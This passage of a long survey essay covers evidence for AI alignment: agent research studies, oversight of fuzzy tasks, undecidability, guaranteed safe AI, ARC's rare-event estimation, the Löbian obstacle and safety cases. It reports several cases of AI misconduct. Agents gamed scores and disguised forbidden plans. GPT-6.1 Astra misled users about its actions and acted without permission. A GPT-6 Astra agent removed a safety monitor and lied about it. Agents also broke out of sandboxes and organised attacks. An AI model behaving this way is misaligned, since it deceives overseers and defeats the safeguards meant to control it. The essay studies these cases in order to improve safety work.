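Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged model to get a better score through random variation, which one of them called "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others imitated the tests in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The cheating did not affect the methods that the researchers reported, but they note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Opus 4.8 itself decided which suspected cases were genuine, so the count would omit any kind of cheating it did not recognise.

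The same model did much worse at research without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent based on Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model receives data unlike its training data. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and additional money for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

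The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and some of their early ideas resembled the authors' own. But they abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as findings. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Another attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways.

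The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, and two papers are a very small sample. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the result may be out of date as a measure of what agents can do. It is still useful to compare with the study by Chen and colleagues, because both used Opus 4.8. The agents succeeded when people had already decided what to measure, but failed when they had to decide what would count as an answer.

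### Telling good research from research that looks good

Deciding whether a new model is safe requires the kind of judgement that the agents lacked. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, use Leike's distinction between crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, and fuzzy ones, on which experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard to supervise because people's judgements about them are systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues put much of alignment research in this group. A developer cannot safely deploy a powerful model to see whether it does harm, so it has to decide how much it can infer about the model's behaviour in deployment from indirect evidence, such as results from tests or from weaker models.

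They argue that this could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if no AI researcher is trying to deceive them. If developers train agents on human approval, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. As research grows in volume and complexity, reviewers will have less time for each result and may eventually be unable to follow some arguments.

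Correct results can be misleading too when people combine them. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of scheming, and each of ten studies doubles the odds that it is not. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, so the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory has a 10% chance of being false, and the studies provide no evidence when it is, the chance of scheming is about 5%, even though no study contains an error of its own. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such assumptions.

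Checking is often easier than doing the work, and Kirgis and colleagues found some sign that this holds for research. Their agents sent drafts of two papers to AI reviewers, one of which was a separate copy of the same model that saw only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The researchers would need to test it on good papers too to find out whether it can tell them from bad ones.

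Human reviewers are not a perfect standard either. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Carlsmith notes that alignment researchers also disagree about which work in their field is good, but he thinks people can recognise good work well enough to begin. They would be judging AI about as good as the best human experts, which should be much easier than judging a superintelligence. However, people usually have good reason to believe a colleague is trying to do good research, and Carlsmith sees this as an important difference from judging AI.

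Carlsmith proposes starting with research that experiments can check. AI could do a huge amount of this research, including work on better oversight, on how training generalizes and on detecting scheming. People would then use the results to judge the conceptual research that experiments cannot settle. This order is sensible, but Bowkis and colleagues show why it may not be enough. Even after an ordinary alignment experiment, someone must still decide what the result implies for a more powerful model, and if they get this wrong, a developer may learn of the mistake only after releasing the model.

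Leike's answer also depends on progress that has not yet happened. An alignment MVP would not have to solve the whole problem at once, but people would still have to supervise it on fuzzy tasks, and his team made little progress on supervising hard tasks in 2025. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing people and methods on questions whose answers are already known. In one such test, an agent would hide errors in a collection of research papers, and reviewers with AI assistants would try to find them. Researchers could then count the errors the reviewers missed and see what kinds they were.

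## What mathematical proof can settle

A person can check a mathematical proof without trusting whoever found it, and one proof can cover infinitely many cases. For example, a single proof shows that the sum of any two even numbers is even. A proof of alignment would therefore avoid two weaknesses of other evidence: testers cannot run enough trials to rule out very rare failures, and reviewers cannot follow everything a stronger model does. The best-known mathematical result on the subject rules out much less than people often suppose, although it seems to rule out such proofs.

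### Why no checker works for every program

The result starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop on a given input or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. If a halting checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then stops if the checker outputs "runs forever" and loops forever if it outputs "stops". The checker would therefore be wrong about that program.

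Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, if some programs have that property and others lack it. Behaviour here means which outputs a program gives for which inputs. Alignment is such a property if people define it as a test of a model's outputs given its inputs, as Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) do in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*.

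The proof shows that an alignment checker could be used as a halting checker. Suppose that the alignment checker exists, and that a program which runs forever without any output counts as aligned because it does nothing. Let *B* be some misaligned program. To find out whether a program *P* stops on an input *x*, write a new program *Q* that works as follows:

1. When *Q* receives a request, it sets the request aside and runs *P* on *x*.
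2. If *P* stops, *Q* answers the request exactly as *B* would.

If *P* never stops, *Q* never does anything, so it is aligned. If *P* stops, *Q* behaves like *B*, so it is misaligned. The checker's verdict on *Q* would therefore reveal whether *P* stops, which no procedure can do for every program. (If doing nothing counts as misaligned, the same argument works with an aligned program in place of *B*.)

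### What the theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem applies to a checker that must be right about every possible program, but a developer needs to be right about only one. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that answers "no" to every question will never reveal a password. A checker can also approve only the programs it proves safe. It will reject some safe programs but never approve a dangerous one, and developers can try to build systems it can approve.

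People have overstated what the halting problem shows. For example, *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) concludes from it that computers are inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before running them. Computers can do this for a great many algorithms, but not for all.

Melo and colleagues draw the more useful conclusion that alignment should come from a system's architecture instead of being imposed on an arbitrary model afterwards. They point out that people can build endlessly many provably aligned systems from a finite set of provably aligned operations. The difficulty is in the rules for combining operations. A program that reads private files and another that sends messages may each be harmless, but together they can leak the files. A neural network consists of additions, multiplications and other simple steps that mathematicians understand completely, and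 none of those steps is aligned or misaligned.

They also want every system to reach a final state after a finite number of steps. Anyone could then learn what a system does with a given input by running it, though the system could do a lot of harm before it halts. If the number of possible inputs is also finite, someone could in principle try them all, and Rice's theorem would no longer apply. Language models with a limit on the length of their inputs and outputs already meet both conditions. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of just 100 tokens, which is too many to test.

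### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and co-authors, proposes a way to build AI systems that come with proofs, using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability that the AI violates the specification.

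Suppose an AI sets the hourly dose on a hospital's drug pump. In the world model, a patient's body removes half the drug each hour, so a level of *L* milligrams becomes *L*/2 + *d* after a dose of *d*. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100. If the pump cannot deliver more than 50 milligrams at a time, a level of at most 100 becomes at most 100/2 + 50 = 100, so a patient who starts at or below the limit never exceeds it. The verifier only has to check the pump's limit and this arithmetic. The proof would hold whatever the AI's motives were, even if it were far more intelligent than the doctors.

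The main objection is that the proof holds only in the world model. A patient with failing kidneys might remove just 30% of the drug in an hour. A level of 100 would then become 70 + 50 = 120, and the patient would receive an overdose even though the proof contains no mistake. More generally, if a proof limits the probability of harm to *ε* when the world model is right, and the model has a probability *δ* of being wrong in a way that matters, then

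probability of harm ≤ *ε* + *δ*

With an *ε* of one in a billion and a *δ* of 1%, the limit is about 1%, and a proof a thousand times tighter would hardly change it. People have to estimate *δ* from observation, so they still have to weigh evidence even with a proof. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that act only on proofs. These agents' proofs about the outside world depend on assumed probabilities, so the proofs are no more reliable than statistical estimates.

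Dalrymple and his co-authors allow for some of this. The world model need only be detailed enough for the specification and the intended use, and should err on the side of caution where possible. The pump's designers could assume that every patient removes only 30% of the drug and lower the maximum dose to 30 milligrams, since 70 + 30 = 100. The proof would then cover patients with failing kidneys. But the drug could never build up past 60 milligrams in a healthy patient, which might be too little to help. The verifier can also use several world models, or a probability distribution over them, though this helps only if one of them includes the danger. For example, in July 2026, a world model in which OpenAI's agents could not communicate would have supported a valid proof that they could not organise an attack.

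The specification has a similar problem. A pump that delivers nothing, or the wrong drug, satisfies the specification above. For an agent that runs a company, people would have to define which effects are acceptable in almost any situation. A commenter on *Returning to ARC*, an essay about the alternative approach described below, objects that alignment is mainly a relation between a model, the people it serves, their intentions and the circumstances, and only secondarily a property of the model. The same action can be helpful, negligent or manipulative depending on what someone wanted, what they had misunderstood and who else it affects, and none of these facts are inside the model. The best reply is that a specification can be useful without capturing everything people care about. "No program leaves this computer" is much easier to define than "act as we would wish", and a proof of it would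 still be valuable. The proposal is therefore most promising for systems with narrow jobs.

The verifier is the hardest part for general-purpose models. The pump example avoids the problem because the proof concerns the pump and not the network, but this kind of safeguard protects less as people let an AI act in more ways. To prove something about the network itself, the verifier would need some account of how the network works. Paul Christiano returned in August 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment. He wrote that month in *Returning to ARC* that people have to run GPT-5.6 and count to learn how often it solves simple, randomly generated mathematics problems, because nobody can predict even that by analysing its workings.

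### Estimating failure from structure

ARC is trying for something weaker than a proof but more informative than a test. It wants to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically from what the network has learned to compute, even if nobody has ever seen it fail. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes the plan, speaking for himself rather than for ARC:

1. Watch the network during training and record new structure as it forms.
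2. Turn this record into "advice" for an estimator, a program that predicts the network's behaviour from its internal numbers.
3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs the model will receive, and have it estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Train the model further to reduce that estimate.

ARC's estimator must never extrapolate from examined behaviour to unexamined behaviour. Suppose a network accepts 2¹⁰⁰ different inputs, a rough analysis suggests that its average output is 0, and it outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. A tester would estimate the average at 1. The estimator would count only the hundred cases and give 100/2¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero, until it had found a reason in the network for the pattern. By the same rule, it would not treat a model's good behaviour in tests as evidence of good behaviour on untested inputs.

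The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple case in which structure makes a rare event easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, so the probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by waiting for catastrophes would take about 10¹⁸ trials, while estimating the conditions separately takes only three million. But the answer depends heavily on independence. If the conditions always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Winer accepts that such shortcuts can fail, and expects a better analysis to explain each failure. So even the center's very precise estimates are not guarantees.

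### What works on small networks

A single artificial neuron can illustrate the method ARC has developed furthest. Many neurons pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs would typically give an estimate that is off by about 0.006.

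In a larger network, the method starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out the distribution of each layer's values from that of the layer before. It tracks each value's average, how much it varies, and how values vary together. Values in later layers don't follow bell curves exactly, so the method also tracks a limited number of corrections. These quantities are all called cumulants.

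Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested this on simple networks with random weights. In a network with *n* neurons per layer, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to reach an error of about *ε*. They proved that, for small enough errors and a certain class of neurons, their best method takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*². In experiments with 256 neurons per layer, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the method often takes longer in practice because nobody has optimised it for real hardware.

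The method's advantage was greatest for rare events, which matter most for safety. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated the probability of events that happen about once in 570,000 trials, with an error below 30%. A tester who drew that many samples would almost certainly have seen no such event.

Trained networks are harder to analyze. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested ways to estimate how often small language models, with up to four layers, would produce a particular token on randomly assembled text. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and each method was limited to the computation of about 65,000 model runs. The best methods searched for inputs that produced the token, then corrected their estimates for the bias introduced by the search. Another method split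 the network's internal states into two parts and recombined parts from different runs, turning 65,000 real states into more than four billion artificial ones. It needed no example of the rare output but was less accurate.

This is a mixed result for ARC, because the more accurate methods need someone to find a failure first. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* reports that these methods often find no example of the rarest outputs and return an estimate of zero, which is the most dangerous mistake in a safety assessment. The recombination method tends to overestimate rare events, so it can be the better choice when missing a danger is worse than a false alarm. In all these experiments the "failure" was a single token, which a computer can recognise instantly.

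### What is missing for large ones

ARC does not yet have a general way to describe what a network has learned. A random network needs mostly simple corrections, but training can make very complicated ones important. By late 2025 ARC had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only one layer is trained. Winer writes that ARC still has no non-trivial example of learned structure that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". A reply on ARC's behalf in the discussion below *Returning to ARC* says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks.

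The plan depends on watching the network as it trains. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could efficiently learn anything from its code except what it does. If a network ended up like this, analysing it afterwards would be hopeless, but an observer might still have recorded each piece of structure as it formed. Watching the training also matters for the last step of the pipeline, because a model that trains against an estimate may learn to fool the estimator rather than become safer.

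The estimator also needs a description of real inputs. Analyzing a network cannot reveal how often people ask for help with homework, so ARC would learn this from data. Winer considers that acceptable because the world, unlike a trained model, has not been through a process that might teach it to deceive observers. ARC has spent little time on this problem, and even less on deciding what the model should be aligned to. One possible target is the chance that something would look terribly wrong to people investigating an incident. The estimate could rise when a model began to seize power, unless it could do so in a way that investigators would also miss.

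Christiano thinks it very likely that all the behaviour of neural networks has good explanations, but puts the chance that finding them is practical at less than 50%. He gives the Alignment Research Center (ARC) about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses people at research. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invites outsiders to improve its methods for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes.

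### Proving that a successor is safe

Since developers hope that each model will help align the next, a system might one day try to prove that its successor is safe. Here logic sets a limit that has nothing to do with the size of networks. Löb's theorem concerns formal systems, which derive statements from axioms by fixed rules. Write Prov(*X*) for the claim that the system can prove *X*. If the system can prove "Prov(*X*) implies *X*", then it can prove *X* itself, as *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states it. The argument uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself:

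1. Let *S* be the sentence "if the system can prove *S*, then *X*."
2. If the system can prove *S*, it can also prove that it can prove *S*, and the two together give *X*. The system can follow this reasoning, so it proves "Prov(*S*) implies Prov(*X*)".
3. By assumption, it proves "Prov(*X*) implies *X*". It therefore proves "Prov(*S*) implies *X*", which is *S*.
4. Having proved *S*, it can prove Prov(*S*), and so it proves *X*.

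Now let *X* be "0 = 1". A system that could prove "if this system can prove that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" would also prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it can prove is true.

An agent that acts only when it can prove that the action serves its goal might want to build a successor that follows the same rule. It would have to trust the successor without predicting all its choices, as in Vinge's Principle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this requirement Vingean reflection, following work by Fallenstein and Soares in 2015. The obvious way to establish that trust is to prove that whatever the successor can prove is true. Löb's theorem rules this out when the successor's formal system is at least as strong as the agent's own, because the agent would also be proving its own system sound. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, called the Löbian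 obstacle, in 2013.

The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system. Suppose the agent starts with ordinary arithmetic plus a sequence of ten axioms, each asserting only that arithmetic together with the earlier axioms is sound. Its successor could have the first nine axioms, the next successor the first eight, and after ten hand-overs none would be left. Each generation could be better at finding proofs than the last, but it would reason from a weaker set of axioms.

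Several proposals avoid part of the problem. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, so that the first agent still approves each action. This keeps the first agent in control but gives up much of the benefit of a successor. The same paper discusses endless chains of agents in which each agent has a provable reason to activate the next and the strength of their reasoning never falls below a set level. But such trust can go wrong. *Embedded Agency* describes agents that trust their future selves without good reason and put off a task forever because each expects a later one to do it.

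Other work changes what counts as trust. Christiano and co-authors proposed in 2013 that an agent could assign probabilities to statements about its own reasoning instead of requiring proof. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a partial solution and proposes accepting approximate trust in a successor over a limited period. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) identifies the rules of reasoning that produce the obstacle and proposes two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid it. According to *Embedded Agency*, the results so far cover only limited kinds of agent, such as those that seek a good enough result rather than the best possible one.

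### How far this applies to people

People trust others without waiting for proof, and they do not reason in a single formal system. A patient can trust a surgeon because of the surgeon's training and record, while knowing that the surgeon sometimes makes mistakes. Löb's theorem does not rule out trusting a stronger model on similar grounds, although the evidence may be poor for other reasons.

People can still check particular claims made by a stronger model, because a simple program can confirm each step of a proof that no person could have discovered. The model could therefore prove to people that its successor will never exceed a pump's maximum dose. They would still have to decide whether the proof's assumptions fit the real pump and whether the dose limit was the right thing to prove.

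The obstacle does carry over to a model that vouches for its own reasoning, or for a successor that reasons the same way. An unreliable system may give the same assurance as a reliable one, and if both always give it, the assurance is not evidence of reliability. The proof-based agents face the obstacle even when they are perfectly honest and share the same goal, so a model's failure to prove its successor trustworthy would not be a sign of misalignment. The failure would still give people a reason to look for evidence that neither model produced.

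## How much evidence is enough

A developer deciding whether to continue a training run or release a model may have test results, monitoring records, reviewers' judgements and perhaps a proof about one component. Engineers in other dangerous industries combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for the most capable AI models, arguing that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

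The author of a safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. A careful author also lists the doubts that would defeat each sub-claim, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, part of a case that no agent in a training run will break into another company's systems might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
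|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot reach the internet | Other agents tried to break out and failed | The agents in training are more capable than the ones that tried |
| If one gets out, monitors raise an alarm within 15 minutes | Simulated break-outs | Real break-outs look different, or agents alter the records |
| Staff can stop the run before it does damage | Timed drills | Nobody acts on the alarm at night |

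Here the agents do damage only if the first sub-claim and at least one of the others are false. Other top claims hold only if every sub-claim is true, so small doubts add up. If a developer is 95% confident in each of five necessary sub-claims, its confidence in the conclusion is 77% if the doubts are independent, and could be as low as 75% if they are not.

Authors can list only the doubts they think of. A case for OpenAI's tests in early July 2026 might well have left out the danger that agents would organise themselves, because the leaders who restarted the tests did not know about the message board.

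### Inability, control, trustworthiness and deference

In *Safety Cases* (2024), Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types:

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Control: the safeguards around the system would prevent a catastrophe even if it tried to cause one.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause a catastrophe but would not, because it behaves as people intend.
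- Deference: AI advisers that people have good reason to trust judge the system to be safe.

The argument that a model is unable to cause harm is usually the first to fail as models grow stronger. OpenAI can no longer make this argument about computer intrusion, since its agents gained control of some of Hugging Face's servers. The argument may hold for longer for other dangers, such as designing a new biological weapon, provided that models perform as well as they can on the tests.

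Control can still work for a model that nobody trusts. Developers can test it by telling a model to attack the safeguards and seeing whether it gets through. Stronger models are better attackers, though, and when OpenAI directed agents to break out of its research environments, they succeeded. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found, so it can again argue that its safeguards work, but only until a stronger model finds other weaknesses. Control also becomes harder as people give a model more access, which it needs to do more work.

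Once a system can defeat the safeguards, people depend on it being trustworthy. A stronger model may be at least as trustworthy as a weaker one, but the evidence gets worse as models recognise more tests and reveal less in their reasoning.

Deference to AI advisers is meant for systems so far beyond people that people cannot assess the evidence themselves. But people first need grounds for trusting the advisers, which have to come from one of the other arguments. If the advisers are the previous generation of models, any mistake in judging that generation carries over to the next.

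### A case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Marie Buhl and colleagues at AISI develop a trustworthiness argument for a hypothetical agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate and continues this training while the agent works. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the agent would not sabotage the research if four premises hold, and they identify the open research problems for each.

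The first premise is that the agent has become good at debate. The company can count how often the agent wins. But reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that occurs, so if the agent deliberately avoids a way of arguing that would win more often, training will never reinforce it. The case therefore needs a guarantee that the agent explores its options during training, and nobody has shown how to provide one for a model that might resist.

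The second premise is that an agent good at debate is mostly honest, which requires honesty to be the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues gave mathematical support for this in 2018, but only for ideal players. A real debater can make an argument so long and complicated that an honest opponent who knows it is wrong cannot find the faulty step. Judges also have biases that a debater can exploit. This premise is also unproven, and the modest results of debate with human judges do little to support it.

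Next, the agent must not become much less honest once it starts work. Continued training could correct a gradual decline if the first two premises hold and the company keeps judging a fair sample of the agent's work. This training would not prevent the first dishonest result, and it would fail if the agent could tell which results the company was going to judge.

The remaining premise is that the company can tolerate some errors. Suppose the agent produces 10,000 results and 1% are dishonest. If the 100 bad results are scattered across many topics, researchers will find some when they repeat important experiments, and most of the others may do little harm. But if all 100 concern the safety of the next model, they could lead the company to build something dangerous. The company can do more to make this premise true than any of the other three. It can deny the agent the power to do irreversible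 harm in a single action, and it can have people repeat the most important experiments.

The case depends on all four premises. Someone who thought each was 80% likely to be true, independently of the others, would be only 41% confident in all four. For now, the sketch is more useful as a list of what researchers would have to establish than as a reason to trust any particular agent.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

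OpenAI published its first guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026. It wants developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds new complexity.

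According to the outline by thezvi, OpenAI wants its staff to review training tasks and graders and to study earlier runs. They should also test alignment, including under worst-case conditions, track whether the model recognises when it is being tested, and avoid training on its chain of thought. OpenAI also wants people to write dissents describing how the run could go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist then have to approve the run.

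thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that they did not all sit at one level of management. He also wants OpenAI to treat an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. This would greatly improve the evidence. If safeguards stop 99 of 100 attempts, a developer that counts only successful ones discards nearly everything it could learn about the model's motives.

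On 18 November, OpenAI described protections for three stages in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and guards against misuse and misalignment on a large scale after public release. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI no longer connects the environments where it trains its leading models to the live internet. Once employees use a model, it may have access to the internet, their Slack messages and the company's code, so OpenAI relies more on alignment and real-time monitoring.

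When OpenAI's staff start using a model, the company moves from what Clymer calls a control argument towards a trustworthiness argument. It therefore needs good evidence of alignment weeks or months before releasing the model to the public.

OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The switch is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own. In the September incident, 18 minutes passed before a person began looking into the problem. With a delay that long, stopping the model would take about 3% of the total time, so OpenAI has more to gain from noticing problems faster than from stopping the model faster.

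Anthropic makes comparable arguments in its risk reports. In an October 2025 pilot report, it rated the risk that sabotage by Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. Part of its argument was that the model could do little complicated reasoning without writing it down. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the overall rating. Anthropic would need a different argument for a model that could do as much without written reasoning as GPT-6 Astra can.

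### How GPT-6.1 Astra failed

The clearest case in which evidence stopped a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, in an interview that thezvi quotes, that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It was more deceptive, sometimes misleading users about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

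These results justified the decision, because OpenAI needed far less evidence to show that the model misbehaved too often than it would have needed to show that the model was safe.

The decision was also relatively easy. Sam Altman told CNBC that it was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its work is a worse product as well as a less safe one. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra less than a month earlier, so it already had a good model to sell. It also hoped to train future models from the same base, so it did not lose all its work. The episode therefore does not show what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but that failed a safety test.

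OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 against its predecessor but has not said how large a decline would block a release. The two GPT-6.2 models it released in November were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports. OpenAI may have had good reasons to treat the two declines differently, but without a standard set in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether it applied the same one both times.

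### What safety engineers object to

Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. Aircraft are safe because engineers make careful decisions throughout design and manufacture. Before an aircraft flies, engineers test what happens when a bird hits an engine, but this is one step among many. In the AI safety cases that Feakins and colleagues criticise, a developer tests a finished model, finds nothing wrong and argues that it is therefore safe to deploy.

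They want a safety case to begin before development and continue until the system is retired. The people writing it should identify hazards, assess them, decide what level of risk is acceptable, and record how each design decision reduces that risk. Otherwise the case may become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise in which the company approves what it was going to do anyway. They also find gaps in the reasoning. For example, one published sketch claims that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack and cites test results as direct support, but doesn't explain why those results establish the claim.

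In one example, they anticipated the dispute over GPT-6 Astra's architecture. They suggest that managers should consider the risk before building a new kind of network that performs better but hides more of its reasoning. A review after training would be too late, because the developer would already have paid for the model and would have to abandon it or accept that it was harder to monitor.

Aircraft engineers can justify a wing's design because they know how its shape and materials affect the load it can carry. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a training task affects a model's behaviour in new situations, so AI developers often cannot say which decisions make a model safe. They do know the likely effect of some decisions, such as grading the chain of thought or giving agents internet access. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the criticism by requiring documentation before a training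 run continues. But reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, and by then a developer has already made some of the important decisions.

Feakins and colleagues also discuss an objection from Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A company that sets out to argue for safety may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development.

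Clymer and colleagues briefly suggested another remedy, a "risk case" that argues for the opposite conclusion and that a reviewer would read alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But this history does not show that the idea would fail for AI, where much of the danger comes from problems nobody has thought of. The dissents in OpenAI's guidelines serve much the same purpose.

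### Three safeguards that each miss 10%

OpenAI calls its approach "defense in depth", and lists model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. If one fails, another may still work. Suppose a developer has three safeguards and each misses 10% of dangerous attempts. If they fail independently, all three miss

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of the attempts, or 0.1%. If they always fail on the same attempts, they miss 10% between them, and the second and third add nothing. The result can also be better than 0.1%. Three safeguards that cover one another's weaknesses perfectly would miss nothing together.

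Even a little overlap makes a large difference. Suppose some attempts defeat all three safeguards for a shared reason, and the safeguards fail independently on the rest. Each one still misses 10% overall:

| Attempts that defeat all three for a shared reason | Attempts that all three miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

If just one attempt in a hundred exploits a weakness that all three safeguards share, about eleven times as many attempts get through as the developer would calculate by assuming the safeguards fail independently. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would reduce the share of attempts that get through only from 1.07% to 1.01%, so the developer would gain far more by finding the shared weakness.

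AI safeguards may share several weaknesses, and the most important is the model itself. A more capable model may be better at escaping a sandbox and also reveal less in its reasoning. A misaligned model may also attack one safeguard to defeat another. A failure of alignment also caused a failure of monitoring in a case OpenAI disclosed in October, in which a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

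Developers therefore have to test their safeguards together. If at least one safeguard catches the attack in each of about 3,000 simulations, the 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence that the whole system misses fewer than one attack in a thousand. Testing each safeguard separately and multiplying their miss rates takes far fewer trials, but it assumes that the safeguards fail independently, which those trials don't test. The simulations must also include attacks that could defeat every safeguard at once, such as many agents working together.

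### What outside reviewers can check

A company that writes its own safety case chooses the evidence and decides whether it is good enough. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Independent evaluators have mostly tested models from outside the company shortly before release, but some of the main risks depend on how a company uses and supervises models internally. The paper calls for continuous assessments of alignment, the monitoring of internal agents, and those agents' permissions and security controls, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

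AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) supports this view of timing. AISI says that AI progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. An evaluator who arrived just before release would have missed the July attack.

Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of access at an employee's level. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Their terms, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes them, are narrower:

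| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Less than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
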